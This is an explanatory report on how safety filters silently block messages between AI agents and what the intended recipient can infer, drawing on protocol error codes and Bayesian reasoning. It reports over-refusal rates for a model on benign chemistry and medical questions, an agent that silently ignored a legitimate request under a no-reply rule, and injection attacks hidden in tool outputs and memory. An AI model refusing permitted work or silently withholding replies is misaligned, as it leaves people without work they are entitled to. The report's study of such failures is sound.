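# Silent blocking versus disclosed refusals when AI agents deal with other agents

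## Why a missing message is ambiguous

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation. They have begun to deal with one another, asking for prices, trading information and delegating work. An agent's developer or owner may add an output filter, a program (often a classifier) that inspects what the agent is about to send and can block it to keep dangerous content from getting out. The intended recipient of a blocked message, called the counterpart here, acts for a different person or organisation and has to decide what to do when the message doesn't arrive.

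Take a purchase of solvent. A paint maker's agent asks a chemical supplier's agent for a price on 200 litres of acetone. The seller's agent writes an ordinary quote with a price, a purity grade and a delivery date. A chemistry classifier on the seller's side scores this combination of substance, purity and quantity as too risky and stops the quote. The buyer's agent receives nothing. At least four histories fit what it has seen:

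- The filter stopped an acceptable quote.
- The filter stopped something hostile, such as text meant to hijack the buyer's agent.
- The seller's agent chose not to send anything. This is withholding.
- Neither a filter nor a choice played any part: the network lost the quote, the seller's system crashed, or the quote is merely late.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines an agent as knowing a fact only if the fact holds in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. All four histories leave the buyer's agent with the same empty inbox, so it knows neither that the seller withheld a quote nor that a filter acted. It may still have grounds to think one history more likely than another. A late quote eventually arrives, but if the network can delay a message for an arbitrary time, no deadline lets the agent tell for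 certain whether a quote is late or was stopped. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* includes such delays in its model of communication.

The buyer's agent could ask what happened to a missing quote for 200 litres of acetone. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols, the shared rules by which agents exchange messages, and found increasingly mature support for transport and message formats but little for clarification or verification. So the agent would probably have to send its question as ordinary text. If a classifier had stopped the quote, an honest answer might have to pass the same classifier.

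Existing lists of agent failures do not quite cover silent blocking, in which a separate program stops a willing agent's answer. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) sorts the failures of agents that call other agents into seven kinds, including crashes, timeouts, refusals and confident wrong answers. None of the seven fits a silent block, since a refusal on this list is the agent's own decision to decline. The caller in Mittal's setting sees only the other agent's advertised skills and responses, not its model or the software around it, so a silent block looks like a timeout. Mittal regards timeouts as a solved problem because callers can wait and retry. Retrying makes sense when an answer is lost, but it is a poor remedy for a blocked answer because the filter may well stop the same text again.

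### How an ordinary message gets stopped

A false positive is an acceptable message that the filter blocks. Some false positives result from deliberate policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic chose to block some content that was very likely benign as a safety margin, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a looser filter would need more research first. Its August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests, and it expects some false positives to remain.

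Chemistry offers a close parallel to the solvent quote. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked Fable 5 the same 800 basic questions, such as a compound's molecular weight or number of rings, at different reasoning settings. The model refused 38 of them at low, 60 at medium and 75 at high, or roughly 5% to 9%.

Medicine fared worse before the August update. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates from 8.0% on one set of specialist clinical questions with images to 99.4% on a set of rare-disease cases. On one text benchmark, 266 of 305 refusals came back as empty text with a code marking a refusal. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked, which is nearly the same position as the seller's agent with its finished quote. When the 1,115 refused rare-disease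 cases were retried with a more neutral prompt, 1,011 were refused again. The refusals were also too irregular for an outsider to predict. Of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same subset of the data, the model answered two and refused one.

Both studies used questions from people testing a model, and neither measured messages between agents. They make the blocked quote plausible but don't show how often a quote would be blocked. They also suggest that the buyer's agent cannot rule out a block just because last week's quote got through.

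The frequency that matters to the counterpart is the block rate, the probability that the filter stops a message the agent tried to send. It covers both harmful and acceptable messages. If a seller's agent tries to send 1,000 messages and the filter stops 50, the block rate is 5%, regardless of how many of the 50 were harmless.

After a block, the buyer's agent receives one of three things, depending on how the operators built the system. In a silent drop, it receives nothing, as in the solvent example above. In a generic error, it receives a reply that something failed, such as "request could not be completed", with no mention of a filter. In a block notice, it receives a message that a filter stopped an output.

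### When silence counts as defection

A missing quote may be an injury or just a nuisance, depending on what the two agents were doing. The usual model for dealings in which each side could exploit the other is the prisoner's dilemma. In its simplest version, the benefit-cost form, each side chooses whether to give up c so that the other gains b, where b is larger than c. If both cooperate, each ends up with b − c. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, it ends up with −c and the other gets b. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* explains that switching to defection raises a player's own payoff whatever the other does, yet mutual defection leaves both with less than mutual cooperation.

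Suppose the paint maker and the supplier deal every week. The paint maker's agent discloses how much solvent its factory will need, which helps the supplier plan but weakens the paint maker's bargaining position. The supplier's agent sends a firm quote, which helps the paint maker plan but commits the supplier to a price. Let each message give its recipient a benefit of b = 3 and its sender a loss of c = 1, so that a full exchange is worth 2 to each side. If the paint maker's agent discloses its forecast and no quote arrives, the paint maker's payoff is −1 whether the supplier withheld the quote or a filter blocked it, so the paint maker can't tell from its payoff which of the two happened.

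The seller's payoff may depend on why the quote never arrived. A seller that withholds the quote keeps the full 3. If a filter blocked the quote, the seller has 2 if the cost was in preparing it, or 3 if the cost was only in having to honour the price. A block can therefore leave a cooperative seller worse off than a selfish one, but the buyer's agent does not see the seller's payoff.

Defection means choosing to benefit oneself at the other party's expense when cooperation was possible. A missing message is defection only if sending it was the cooperative move, the seller was able to send it, and the seller gained by withholding it. A seller that takes the buyer's forecast and sends no price has defected. A seller that is out of acetone and ignores a stranger's enquiry has withheld a reply but taken nothing from anyone. If a filter blocked an honest quote, the seller cooperated as far as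 it could. If the filter blocked an attempt to hijack the buyer's agent, the seller did act against the buyer, who is better off without the message.

### Execution errors and perception errors

The blocked quote is an execution error, in which an agent intends one action and a different one takes place. The theory of cooperation has a standard way to model such errors. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) assumes that intended cooperation fails with probability μ, while defection always succeeds. A player who intends to cooperate with probability χ therefore does so with probability (1 − μ)χ. If μ is a block rate of 5%, a seller that always intends to quote delivers a quote 95% of the time.

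This one-sidedness fits a filter well when a seller defects by withholding a quote. The filter can block a quote but cannot create one, so withholding always succeeds. A seller that defects by sending something harmful may fail, because the filter may block that too. The standard model does not cover this second kind of seller.

A perception error, by contrast, leaves the two sides with different records of what was done. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* gives each kind of error its own probability. A would-be cooperator accidentally defects with probability e₁, and an observer misreads the action with probability e₂. The observer therefore sees a would-be cooperator cooperate with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂, where the last term covers cases in which the cooperator accidentally defects and the observer misreads this as cooperation. If e₁ is 5% and e₂ is 2%,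 this probability is 93.2%. With these values, the observer sees a would-be defector defect 98% of the time, because only a perception error can change what the observer sees.

A filter can cause both errors by blocking a single quote. Stopping the quote is the execution error. The second error occurs only if nobody tells the seller's agent about the block, because its log then still shows the quote as sent.

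| Who knows of the block | Seller's record | Buyer's record | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | Sent a quote | Received nothing, cause unknown | Execution and perception |
| Only the sender | Wrote a quote, filter stopped it | Received nothing or a generic error, cause unknown | Execution and perception |
| Only the counterpart | Sent a quote | Filter stopped a quote | Execution and perception |
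| Both | Wrote a quote, filter stopped it | Filter stopped a quote | Execution only |

By default, the sender's side can easily be the only one that knows a message was blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a person using the company's apps sees a notice when a block switches the conversation to another model. Software that calls the model directly gets a normal response with a stop reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback model. If the seller's agent runs on such software, the seller's side receives the stop reason, and the buyer learns of it only if the seller has arranged to pass it on.

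Email has worked in a similar way for decades. *RFC 5321*, the standard for internet mail (Klensin, 2008), describes a long tradition that mail is either delivered or returned. It calls dropping mail without notifying the sender "extremely dangerous", though permitted in practice. But the non-delivery notice goes to the sender, not the intended recipient. Even if a mail system never dropped anything silently, the buyer would not learn that a message meant for it had been returned.

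The opposite can happen when a marketplace runs the filter and tells only the buyer. The seller's agent then treats its quote as received, and may interpret the lack of an order as a rejection.

### When a notice is public

A private signal is information that only one side receives. A public signal is information that both sides receive and know the other has received. Only the table's last row, where both sides have the information, can therefore describe a public signal, and only if each side also knows that the other has received it.

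Suppose the seller's software receives a stop reason and the marketplace separately sends the buyer a block notice. Both agents know about the block, but the seller's agent cannot tell that the buyer's agent knows. It cannot rule out that the buyer saw only an unexplained silence and took it as a defection, so the seller may start guarding against retaliation that the buyer does not intend. Even though both private notices were accurate, they left room for mistrust that damages repeated cooperation.

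Halpern and Moses illustrate the gap with a puzzle about children who have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not its own. The father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that they are. If two or more children are muddy, every child already knew that the announcement was true. The muddy children still need it to work out their own state, because it lets each child know that the others heard it too. If the father had told each child privately, the information would not have helped.

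A public signal can be inconclusive. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) describes settings in which everyone sees the same signals, but the signals only indicate that a deviation is more or less likely. A generic error that doesn't name the filter is public in this sense if both agents receive it and each knows that the other did.

Sending each agent a copy of a notice that names both recipients may not make it public, because a copy can go missing just as the quote did. If the seller's agent asks the buyer's agent to confirm that its copy arrived, the confirmation may also get lost, so it needs its own confirmation, and so on. Halpern and Moses illustrate this problem with two generals who will attack only if each is sure that the other will too, and who communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some minimum number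 of delivered messages were enough for them to attack. The general who sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the other would have to attack even if it did not, which makes the last message unnecessary. The same reasoning removes each earlier message in turn, so no number of confirmations is enough. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication cannot create common knowledge (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end) when delivery is not guaranteed.

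Taken strictly, that rules out a fully public block notice sent over an ordinary network. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge that can be attained in many practical cases. They also note that the difficulty disappears when processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents. For the solvent trade, the nearest equivalent would be a marketplace log that both agents are known to read before each deal.

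## What the counterpart receives when a filter blocks a message

When the chemistry classifier stops the supplier's quote for 200 litres of acetone, the reason for the block does not vanish at once. Whoever runs the classifier has it, and usually passes some mark of it back to the software that called the model. The reason then has to survive four steps before the buyer's agent can use it:

1. The model interface, through which the seller's software calls the language model, returns a response with a code for the block.
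2. The seller's agent software reads the code and does something about the missing text.
3. The agent protocol carries a reply to the buyer's side, in whatever categories the protocol has.
4. The buyer's own software receives the reply and shows some or all of it to the buyer's model.

### The mark on the model's response

Web services attach a three-digit status code to every response. A code of 200 means success, and codes from 400 upwards mean an error. Some blocks arrive with a success code, though a developer might expect an error. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that Google runs in front of the Anthropic models it hosts, to catch child sexual abuse material in the images that users submit. When the classifier blocks a request, the response has status 200 and a `blockReason` field in its body. If the software asked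 for a stream, in which the answer arrives piece by piece, Google cancels the stream and sends a block event.

This classifier checks images in requests, not the model's outputs, so it would not have stopped the quote. But it shows how a program can miss a block that the provider has reported. A program that checks only the status code records a success, and one that looks for the exact reason may also miss the block, because the documentation spells the reason `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` in the stream example and `PROHIBTED_CONTENT` in the other. If the live service has the same misspelling, a program needs to look for both spellings.

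Providers have no common label for a blocked message. In 2025, OpenAI's interface returned `content_filter` as the finish reason, the field that records why the text ended. Microsoft's Azure service used the same label when its filter stopped an output, but returned a 400 error when it stopped a prompt. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that developers configure themselves, returned the stop reason `guardrail_intervened` and a substitute text the developer had written in advance. Anthropic's interface returned `refusal` when a classifier cut off an output, even though the model itself had not refused. A developer on the seller's side who takes that word literally will mistake a block for withholding.

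All of these marks go to the software that made the call, so the buyer's agent still depends on the seller to pass on the reason.

### In the seller's software

When a filter blocks a message from the seller's agent, the seller's software receives a code and either no text or a substitute text. Unless the developer has written special handling, the software may send the substitute to the buyer as though the agent had written it. A substitute such as "Sorry, I can't help with this request" is a generic error because it doesn't mention a filter, but the buyer's agent would probably read it as the seller declining to quote. This makes it more misleading than a silent drop, which doesn't suggest a cause.

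*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for text that passes between the models inside a single application. The filter compares each sentence with 20 known attack phrases and scores the closest match. At 0.60 or above, it blocks the text and forwards an empty string without explanation. Between 0.42 and 0.60, it forwards only the first two sentences. If it cut the acetone quote this way, the quote might arrive with its price and purity grade but no delivery date, and a buyer's agent would have little reason to suspect a filter.

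The same experiments show how hard it is to tell from the outcome alone which layer stopped an attack. The researchers ran 90 attacks, hidden in tool outputs and stored memory, against each of several models. On GPT-5, running on Azure, none succeeded with or without ChannelGuard. Without it, Azure's filter stopped 54 and the model itself handled 36 safely. With it, ChannelGuard stopped 32, Azure's filter stopped 22 and the model handled 36. A small Llama model handled all 90 safely by itself, but when ChannelGuard was on, ChannelGuard stopped all 90 instead. The researchers could attribute each outcome because they recorded what every layer did, which a counterpart in another company cannot do.

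The seller's own records may be no more reliable. Some agent software is designed to record messages as sent before they have gone out, which can cause the perception errors described earlier. *Phantom Delivery*, a personal blog post by oolong-tea-2026, examines two bug reports about the agent software OpenClaw. The software records the model's reply in the session transcript before a separate piece of code passes it to the messaging service. If that code fails without raising an error, the transcript still shows the reply as though it had arrived. In WhatsApp groups, emoji reactions got through while text replies silently failed, because the two used different code. A developer who tested the connection with a reaction would have concluded that everything worked.

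Because of this order, a filter's position determines whether the seller's agent treats the quote as sent. A classifier at the model interface acts before the software has any text to record, so the log shows an empty reply. If the filter is instead on the company's outgoing network traffic, the software has already logged the quote as sent by the time the filter blocks it.

In the second bug report, one agent asked another to post a message in a group. OpenClaw teaches its agents to answer coordination messages with a marker meaning "no reply", so that two agents don't answer each other forever. The second agent applied this rule to this legitimate request. It posted nothing, and the first agent was never told. The message went through when the request was worded more strongly, so the connection was working. Strictly, this was withholding, because the second agent made the choice, but the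 first agent couldn't tell it from a block.

The blog post recommends that transcripts mark each message as produced, dispatched, confirmed or failed. A blocked message would need its own status, or it would be marked as failed. "Confirmed" means only that the messaging provider acknowledged receipt. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), a proposal for routing messages between agents through servers, distinguishes infrastructure receiving a message from an agent finishing its work on it. A filter on the buyer's side could block the message between those two points. Two bug reports show that such failures happen, but not how often.

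### What A2A can express

Suppose the supplier's developer has kept the reason for the block and wants to pass it on. An obvious route is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced for agents from different organisations. A2A is designed to let agents work together without access to each other's internals, so the buyer's agent has to rely on what the protocol carries to find out what happened.

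The Agentic AI Foundation, in a guide to version 1.0, lists the four things that A2A standardises:

- an agent card, which describes an agent and how to reach it
- a task, which is a unit of work with a state and a history
- a message
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced

According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, an agent can answer a message with either a task or another message. A task has a state that the other side can check, while a message has no state and ends the interaction. Corti's *Task lifecycle*, the documentation of a commercial A2A service, notes that quick work often comes back as a plain message. A price quote is quick work, so the supplier's reply may have no state in which to record a block.

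If the supplier does open a task, it can end in four ways: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "failed" as finishing with an error and "rejected" as the agent deciding not to perform the task. For the acetone quote, "rejected" would be false, because the supplier's agent decided to perform the task and did so. "Failed" would be true but would fit a crashed database equally well. "Completed" would be the worst choice, but carelessly written software could easily close the task that way, with an empty artifact, because the model call returned a success code.

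A2A also has error codes for requests that fail before or outside a task. AGNTCY's *a2a-lf 0.2.4*, a software library for the protocol, defines nine codes specific to A2A, including ones for an unknown task, an unsupported content type, an invalid agent response and an unsupported version. None covers a block by a filter or policy. The A2A project's kit for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, adds errors for callers who have not proved their identity or lack permission, but these don't concern the content of the answer.

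The protocol's designers did consider how much a permission error should reveal. General Intelligence Systems reproduces the error rules, under which a server must tell a caller that it lacks permission and should name the missing permission, but must not reveal that a resource exists if the caller has no right to it. An A2A notice that a message was blocked would raise a similar conflict, since a precise reason can help someone get around the filter.

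Even when an agent sets the correct state, the buyer may not receive it. A2A messages can travel over different technical formats, known as bindings. Corti's service reports "rejected" only on the JSON-RPC binding. On the REST binding, it changes the state to "failed" and attaches a description. Two buyers using different bindings could make the same request of the same agent, get the same refusal and record different outcomes if their software reads only the state. Under Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a buyer that subscribes to updates on a task that has already ended gets an "unsupported operation" error about the subscription, and has to fetch the task to see how it ended.

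The supplier's developer still has two options. One is to mark the task as failed and explain the block in the accompanying text. The buyer's model can read that text, but ordinary software can't sort it reliably. The other is to use a protocol extension. A2A lets an agent declare in its card that callers must support a given extension, so a marketplace could define a standard block notice and require every trader to support it. This would require agreement among traders but no change to A2A.

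### What MCP can express

Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools and data. The supplier could offer its quoting service as an MCP tool, a program on the supplier's server that the buyer's software calls.

An MCP server can report a failure as a tool error or a protocol error. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that a tool error is formally a successful result with the field `isError` set to true, and the model reads it. A protocol error is an error response that the buyer's client software catches and the model never sees, as Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* describes. That document proposes reporting badly formed inputs as tool errors, on the grounds that a model that can't see why its call failed can't correct the call and so keeps failing.

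Likewise, if the supplier's server reports the blocked quote as a protocol error, the reason gets through the first three steps but stops at the fourth, inside the buyer's software. The buyer's model then receives only what its developer chose to pass on, which may be nothing. If the server instead returns a tool error with the text "a safety filter stopped this quote", the model can read the reason and act on it.

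Neither route has a category for filter blocks. The `isError` field covers any failure of the tool. For protocol errors, developers can define most of the error numbers in the Model Context Protocol, so the supplier could reserve one for filter blocks. The buyer's software could not interpret it, though, unless the two companies had agreed on its meaning.

The July 2026 version of MCP also lets a server omit tools without returning an error, by listing only the tools the caller has permission to use (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A buyer without permission to request bulk quotes wouldn't see the tool for requesting them and might conclude that the supplier doesn't sell in bulk.

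The protocol's errors can be very exact where its designers chose to make them so. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026) tested software kits for several agent protocols, including how they handle a difficult counterpart. When a counterpart supported only an invented protocol version, MCP software refused it within about 4 milliseconds with an error naming the version, and the newer form of the error also listed the versions the server supported. An agent can use that information to correct its next attempt. Another failure in the same tests produced only a text-parsing error that gave a character position but didn't identify the agent involved.

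### Timeouts

A timeout comes from the buyer's own software, which stops waiting and reports to the buyer's agent that no answer came. The Model Context Protocol currently has no code for such local errors, and under its specification, developers should make sure that nobody can mistake one for an error from the other side. The distinction matters because, unlike a timeout, a failure report proves that something on the supplier's side was working well enough to send it.

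A silent drop may not produce a timeout. None of the kits in *The Cost of Saying Hello* timed out or retried when a counterpart was slow. The delay grew with the number of exchanges the protocol needed before work could start. Longer delays might have triggered a timeout or a retry, but a buyer's developer shouldn't assume that the kit will detect a missing quote.

This weakens Mittal's assumption that deadlines and retries handle timeouts. Mittal also distinguishes a crash, in which the agent does not respond, from an omission, in which it is too slow or drops the request, and treats both as directly observable. But the caller observes the same thing in both cases, which is no response. A refusal is observable if the agent's developer has built it to report one. An unreported refusal or a silent block also leaves the caller with no response, so the caller has four possible causes to consider.

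### Eighteen protocols and an older language

The problem extends well beyond A2A and MCP. In their April 2026 comparison, Yuan and colleagues rated 18 protocols on nine features, including error handling. Five protocols, including A2A and MCP, had explicit support for error handling, twelve had partial support and one had little or none. But the researchers also found a gap in protocols that scored well. These protocols report errors with web status codes and standard error objects, which work well for an unavailable service or a missing resource, but less well when an agent refuses a request under its own policy or can't make sense of it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the recipient cannot easily tell whether the other agent timed out, hit a network error or rejected the request for policy reasons.

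They also find that Internet protocols often number and acknowledge each message, while agent messaging seldom does and relies on the underlying connection instead. An agent therefore can't reliably tell a lost message from a refused or outdated one. Developers write their own code to diagnose failures and decide on retries, and an agent that misreads a refusal may delegate the task wrongly or leave it undone.

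Yuan and colleagues based the ratings on official specifications and describe them as an interpretive summary. They did not test what recipients concluded when real agents failed. The finding is also slightly too strong for A2A, because their examples of its task states include "failed" and "cancelled" but omit "rejected", which shows a recipient that the other agent declined. The finding still holds for the blocked quote, because the only A2A state that signals a policy decision attributes that decision to the agent.

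Agent designers had finer distinctions more than twenty years ago. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, published an agent communication language in which each message carried a label for what its sender was doing. Three of the labels concern answers that a requester did not want:

- "Refuse" meant that the agent would not perform the action, and gave a reason.
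- "Failure" meant that the agent had tried to perform it and had not succeeded, again with a reason.
- "Not-understood" meant that the agent could not interpret the message it had received.

In FIPA's standard exchange for requests, an agent could first answer "agree" and later had to report either a result or a failure. If the acetone deal had run this way, the supplier's agent would have agreed to quote, the filter would have stopped the quote, and the agent would have sent "failure" with the filter as the reason. The earlier "agree" would have given the buyer some evidence that the supplier had been willing to quote. Current A2A states can provide nearly the same evidence, since a task that goes through "working" before "failed" at least shows that the agent took it on.

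Yuan and colleagues describe FIPA's language as tied to hand-built vocabularies and often too brittle for open settings, weaknesses that its modern successors avoid. They also point out that language models may mislabel their own messages, for instance by presenting a proposal as plain information. A model could therefore send "refuse" when it meant "failure". FIPA's labels also could not show whether the sender was honest. A supplier that had decided not to quote could agree, wait and then report a failure.

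### How older internet protocols report a block

Designers of internet protocols have faced the same choice for decades. An administrator can configure a firewall, which filters network traffic, to drop a packet or reject it. If the firewall drops the packet, the sender gets no reply and waits until its own software gives up. If the firewall rejects the packet, it can send a connection reset, which a working machine also sends when no program is listening at that address. The reset quickly shows the sender that it can't connect, but not that a firewall was responsible. The firewall can instead reply "communication administratively prohibited", which discloses a deliberate block but not the person or policy behind it.

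Mail systems traditionally return undelivered mail to the sender, but Klensin's RFC 5321 makes an exception for hostile content. If a system finds an attack in a message, the default is to send no non-delivery notice, since the sender's address may well be forged. When a server does refuse a message, it often replies with code 550, which covers a nonexistent mailbox, a lack of access and a rejection "for policy reasons". Unless the server adds a clear explanation in words, the sender is in much the same position as the buyer's agent that received a generic error.

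HTTP status code 451, which Tim Bray defined in RFC 7725 (2016), means that a legal demand prevents access to a page. The reply should explain who made the demand and under what law, and include a link labelled "blocked-by" that identifies whoever is carrying out the block. If a court orders an internet provider to block a site, for example, the explanation should name the court and the link should identify the provider. Bray warned that nobody can rely on receiving a 451, because an authority may forbid disclosure of the block as well as access to the page.

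The most detailed scheme belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. A DNS server that could not answer used to have only a few broad codes, and software had to guess what they meant. Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, in *Extended DNS Errors*, added 25 more specific codes, four of which concern blocking:

- **Blocked**: the operator of the server has put the name on a blocklist under its own security policy.
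- **Censored**: someone other than the operator required the block.
- **Filtered**: the client itself asked for names of this kind to be blocked.
- **Prohibited**: the server will not serve this client, whatever name it asks for.

The first three distinguish blocks by who wanted them, even though the blocks would look identical to the client. In the solvent trade, "blocked" would mean that the supplier's own company runs the chemistry classifier, and "censored" that a model provider or a regulator imposed it. "Filtered" would mean that the paint maker had asked the marketplace to screen what its agent receives. "Prohibited" would mean that the supplier does not deal with this buyer. Each calls for a different response. If a provider imposed the filter, the buyer could try a supplier that uses another provider. If the buyer requested the filter itself, it should ask its own staff.

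The same standard lists "network error" and "not ready" as separate codes, so a client can tell a technical fault from a block made for policy reasons. It also has a code for a forged answer, which a server can attach when policy leads it to return false data in place of the real record. This is the closest precedent for substitute text, and the server uses the code to disclose the substitution.

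Kumari and colleagues also give an example of a vague error causing harm. Some DNS servers check digital signatures and return a general "server failure" when a record does not pass. According to a measurement they cite, about 11% of clients that get this error ask another server, which may not check signatures and may return a harmful address. A client given the reason could have stopped. A buyer's agent that receives an unexplained error might likewise take its request to a seller with no filter, which defeats the purpose of the block if the filter was right.

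Like the reason for the acetone block, DNS codes can be lost in transit. A query often passes through several servers, and each may forward the code, replace it with its own or leave it out. When a response is too large, servers should remove these codes before anything else. A forwarded code also appears to come from the last server in the chain, so the standard recommends naming the original source in an accompanying text. Without encryption or signatures, anyone along the route can insert a false code, so the standard requires clients to treat the codes as diagnostic information and not to change how they process the answer because of them. Under the same rule, a buyer's agent in the marketplace would log a block notice but still treat the quote as missing.

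The accompanying text was meant for human readers, and DNS engineers are still working on a form that software can use. *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS*, a draft by Wing, Reddy and colleagues (July 2026), would give this text a fixed structure so that a client could read the details of a block and display or log them. The draft had reached its 27th numbered revision, which suggests that agreeing on the format of a block notice takes time even when the codes already exist.

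The table sorts these mechanisms by what the counterpart receives. The counterpart is the intended recipient for email, and whoever made the request for firewalls, the web and DNS.

| Mechanism | What reaches the counterpart | Signal type | What it reveals about who ordered the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's stop reason that the seller does not forward | Nothing | Silent drop | Nothing |
| ChannelGuard block | Empty text | Silent drop | Nothing |
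| Substitute text from a guardrail | A sentence that may read like the agent's own refusal | Generic error | Nothing, or wrongly suggests the agent |
| A2A "failed" with no explanation | A task that ended in an error | Generic error | Nothing |
| A2A "rejected" | A task that the agent declined | Reports withholding, so false for a filter block | Wrongly suggests the agent |
| MCP tool error | Text that the model can read | Block notice if the text names the filter, otherwise generic error | Whatever the text includes |
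| MCP protocol error | An error that stops at the buyer's software | Silent drop for the model, unless the software passes it on | Nothing to the model |
| FIPA "failure" | A failed attempt with a reason | Block notice if the reason names the filter | Whatever the reason includes |
| Firewall drop | Nothing | Silent drop | Nothing |
| Firewall reject with a connection reset | The same reply as from an unused address | Generic error | Nothing |
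| Firewall "administratively prohibited" | A statement that a rule blocked the traffic | Block notice | That someone set a rule, but not who |
| Email discard | Nothing | Silent drop | Nothing |
| Email bounce | Nothing, since the notice goes to the sender | Silent drop | Nothing to the recipient |
| HTTP 451 | A legal reason and a "blocked-by" link | Block notice | Who carries out the block and, if the reply explains it, who demanded it |
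| DNS "server failure" alone | A failure with no cause | Generic error | Nothing |
| DNS Blocked | A code for the operator's blocklist | Block notice | The server's operator |
| DNS Censored | A code for an outside requirement | Block notice | Someone other than the operator, not named |
| DNS Filtered | A code for a requested block | Block notice | The client itself |
| DNS Prohibited | A code for an unauthorised client | Notice of refused access | That the server does not accept this client |

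## What the counterpart can infer from silence, an error or a notice

Whether it has an empty inbox, a generic error or a block notice, the buyer's agent has to reason backwards to a cause. Bayes' rule shows how. For each possible cause, the agent multiplies how common the cause is by how often it leads to what the agent saw. Dividing each product by the total for all causes gives the probability of that cause:

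P(cause | observation) = P(cause) × P(observation | cause) ÷ the sum of this product over all causes

### One round of trading

The numbers in this example are illustrative. In each round, the seller's agent withholds its message 5% of the time, sends a hostile message 1% of the time and sends an ordinary message 94% of the time. The filter stops 90% of hostile messages and 1% of ordinary ones. The network loses 1% of the messages that the filter lets through.

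Withholding always produces silence, so it accounts for 5 silent rounds in every 100. Blocked hostile messages add 0.90 (90% of 1), blocked ordinary messages add 0.94 (1% of 94) and lost messages add 0.93, for a total of 7.77. The seller therefore chose the silence in 64% of silent rounds (5 of 7.77).

| Cause | Rounds in 100 | After silence | After a generic error | After a block notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
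| Seller withheld | 5.00 | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile message, blocked | 0.90 | 12% | 32% | 49% |
| Ordinary message, blocked | 0.94 | 12% | 34% | 51% |
| Message lost | 0.93 | 12% | 34% | 0% |

The generic-error column assumes that the marketplace sends the same error for blocked and lost messages, and that the seller cannot fake it. Withholding then produces no error, so an error rules it out and leaves the other three causes about equally likely. A true block notice also rules out a lost message.

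The notice therefore rules out withholding, but it makes the buyer's agent consider a hostile attempt about four times as likely as it did after silence. After silence, the agent sees a 76% chance that the seller either withheld or attempted something hostile. After a notice, that falls to 49%, all of it for a hostile attempt, which is the more serious charge. If the buyer regards a hostile attempt as more than about 1.7 times as bad as withholding, an honest seller whose quote the filter stopped by mistake looks worse on average with the notice than without it.

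Notices also change what the counterpart can infer from silence. If the marketplace reports every block, a round with neither a message nor a notice must be due to withholding or loss, so the probability of withholding rises from 64% to 84%. This makes a seller that withholds easier to suspect, even though it never triggers a notice.

### How the false-positive rate changes the result

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define a filter's false-positive rate as the probability that it rejects an output, given that the output is safe. This differs from the share of blocks that are mistaken. In the example, the false-positive rate is 1%, but 51% of blocked messages are ordinary because ordinary messages are much more common.

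Before the block, the odds that a message is hostile rather than ordinary are 1 to 94. The filter stops 90% of hostile messages and 1% of ordinary ones, so it is 90 times as likely to stop a hostile message. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by this ratio, which gives odds of 90 to 94 after a notice. If the false-positive rate were below about 0.96%, the blocked message would more likely be hostile than not.

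Published rates fall on both sides of that line. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built at Anthropic to stop information about chemical weapons. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from the company's chat service. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version flagged 0.05% of queries when it ran on live traffic in December 2025.

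Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the closest figure for an agent's own behaviour. In auto mode, a classifier checks the coding agent's riskier actions, including sending data to outside services, before they run. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 from employees' real work.

The table puts these rates into the example and leaves everything else unchanged.

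| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Withheld, after silence | Hostile, after a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues, all flags on live traffic | 73% | 95% |
| 0.38% | Sharma and colleagues, added refusals on live traffic | 69% | 72% |
| 0.4% | Anthropic, harmless agent actions | 69% | 71% |
| 1% | Illustrative | 64% | 49% |
| 1.50% | Sharma and colleagues, MMLU chemistry | 61% | 39% |
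| 26.05% | Sharma and colleagues, GPQA chemistry | 16% | 4% |

Silence and notices both become stronger evidence against the seller as a filter gets more precise. If the filter often blocks harmless messages, the buyer's agent can attribute most silences to those mistakes and should infer little from a notice. If it rarely does, such mistakes explain few silences, and a notice nearly always follows something hostile. A supplier quoting for acetone is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top, because its messages look more like technical chemistry than average chat.

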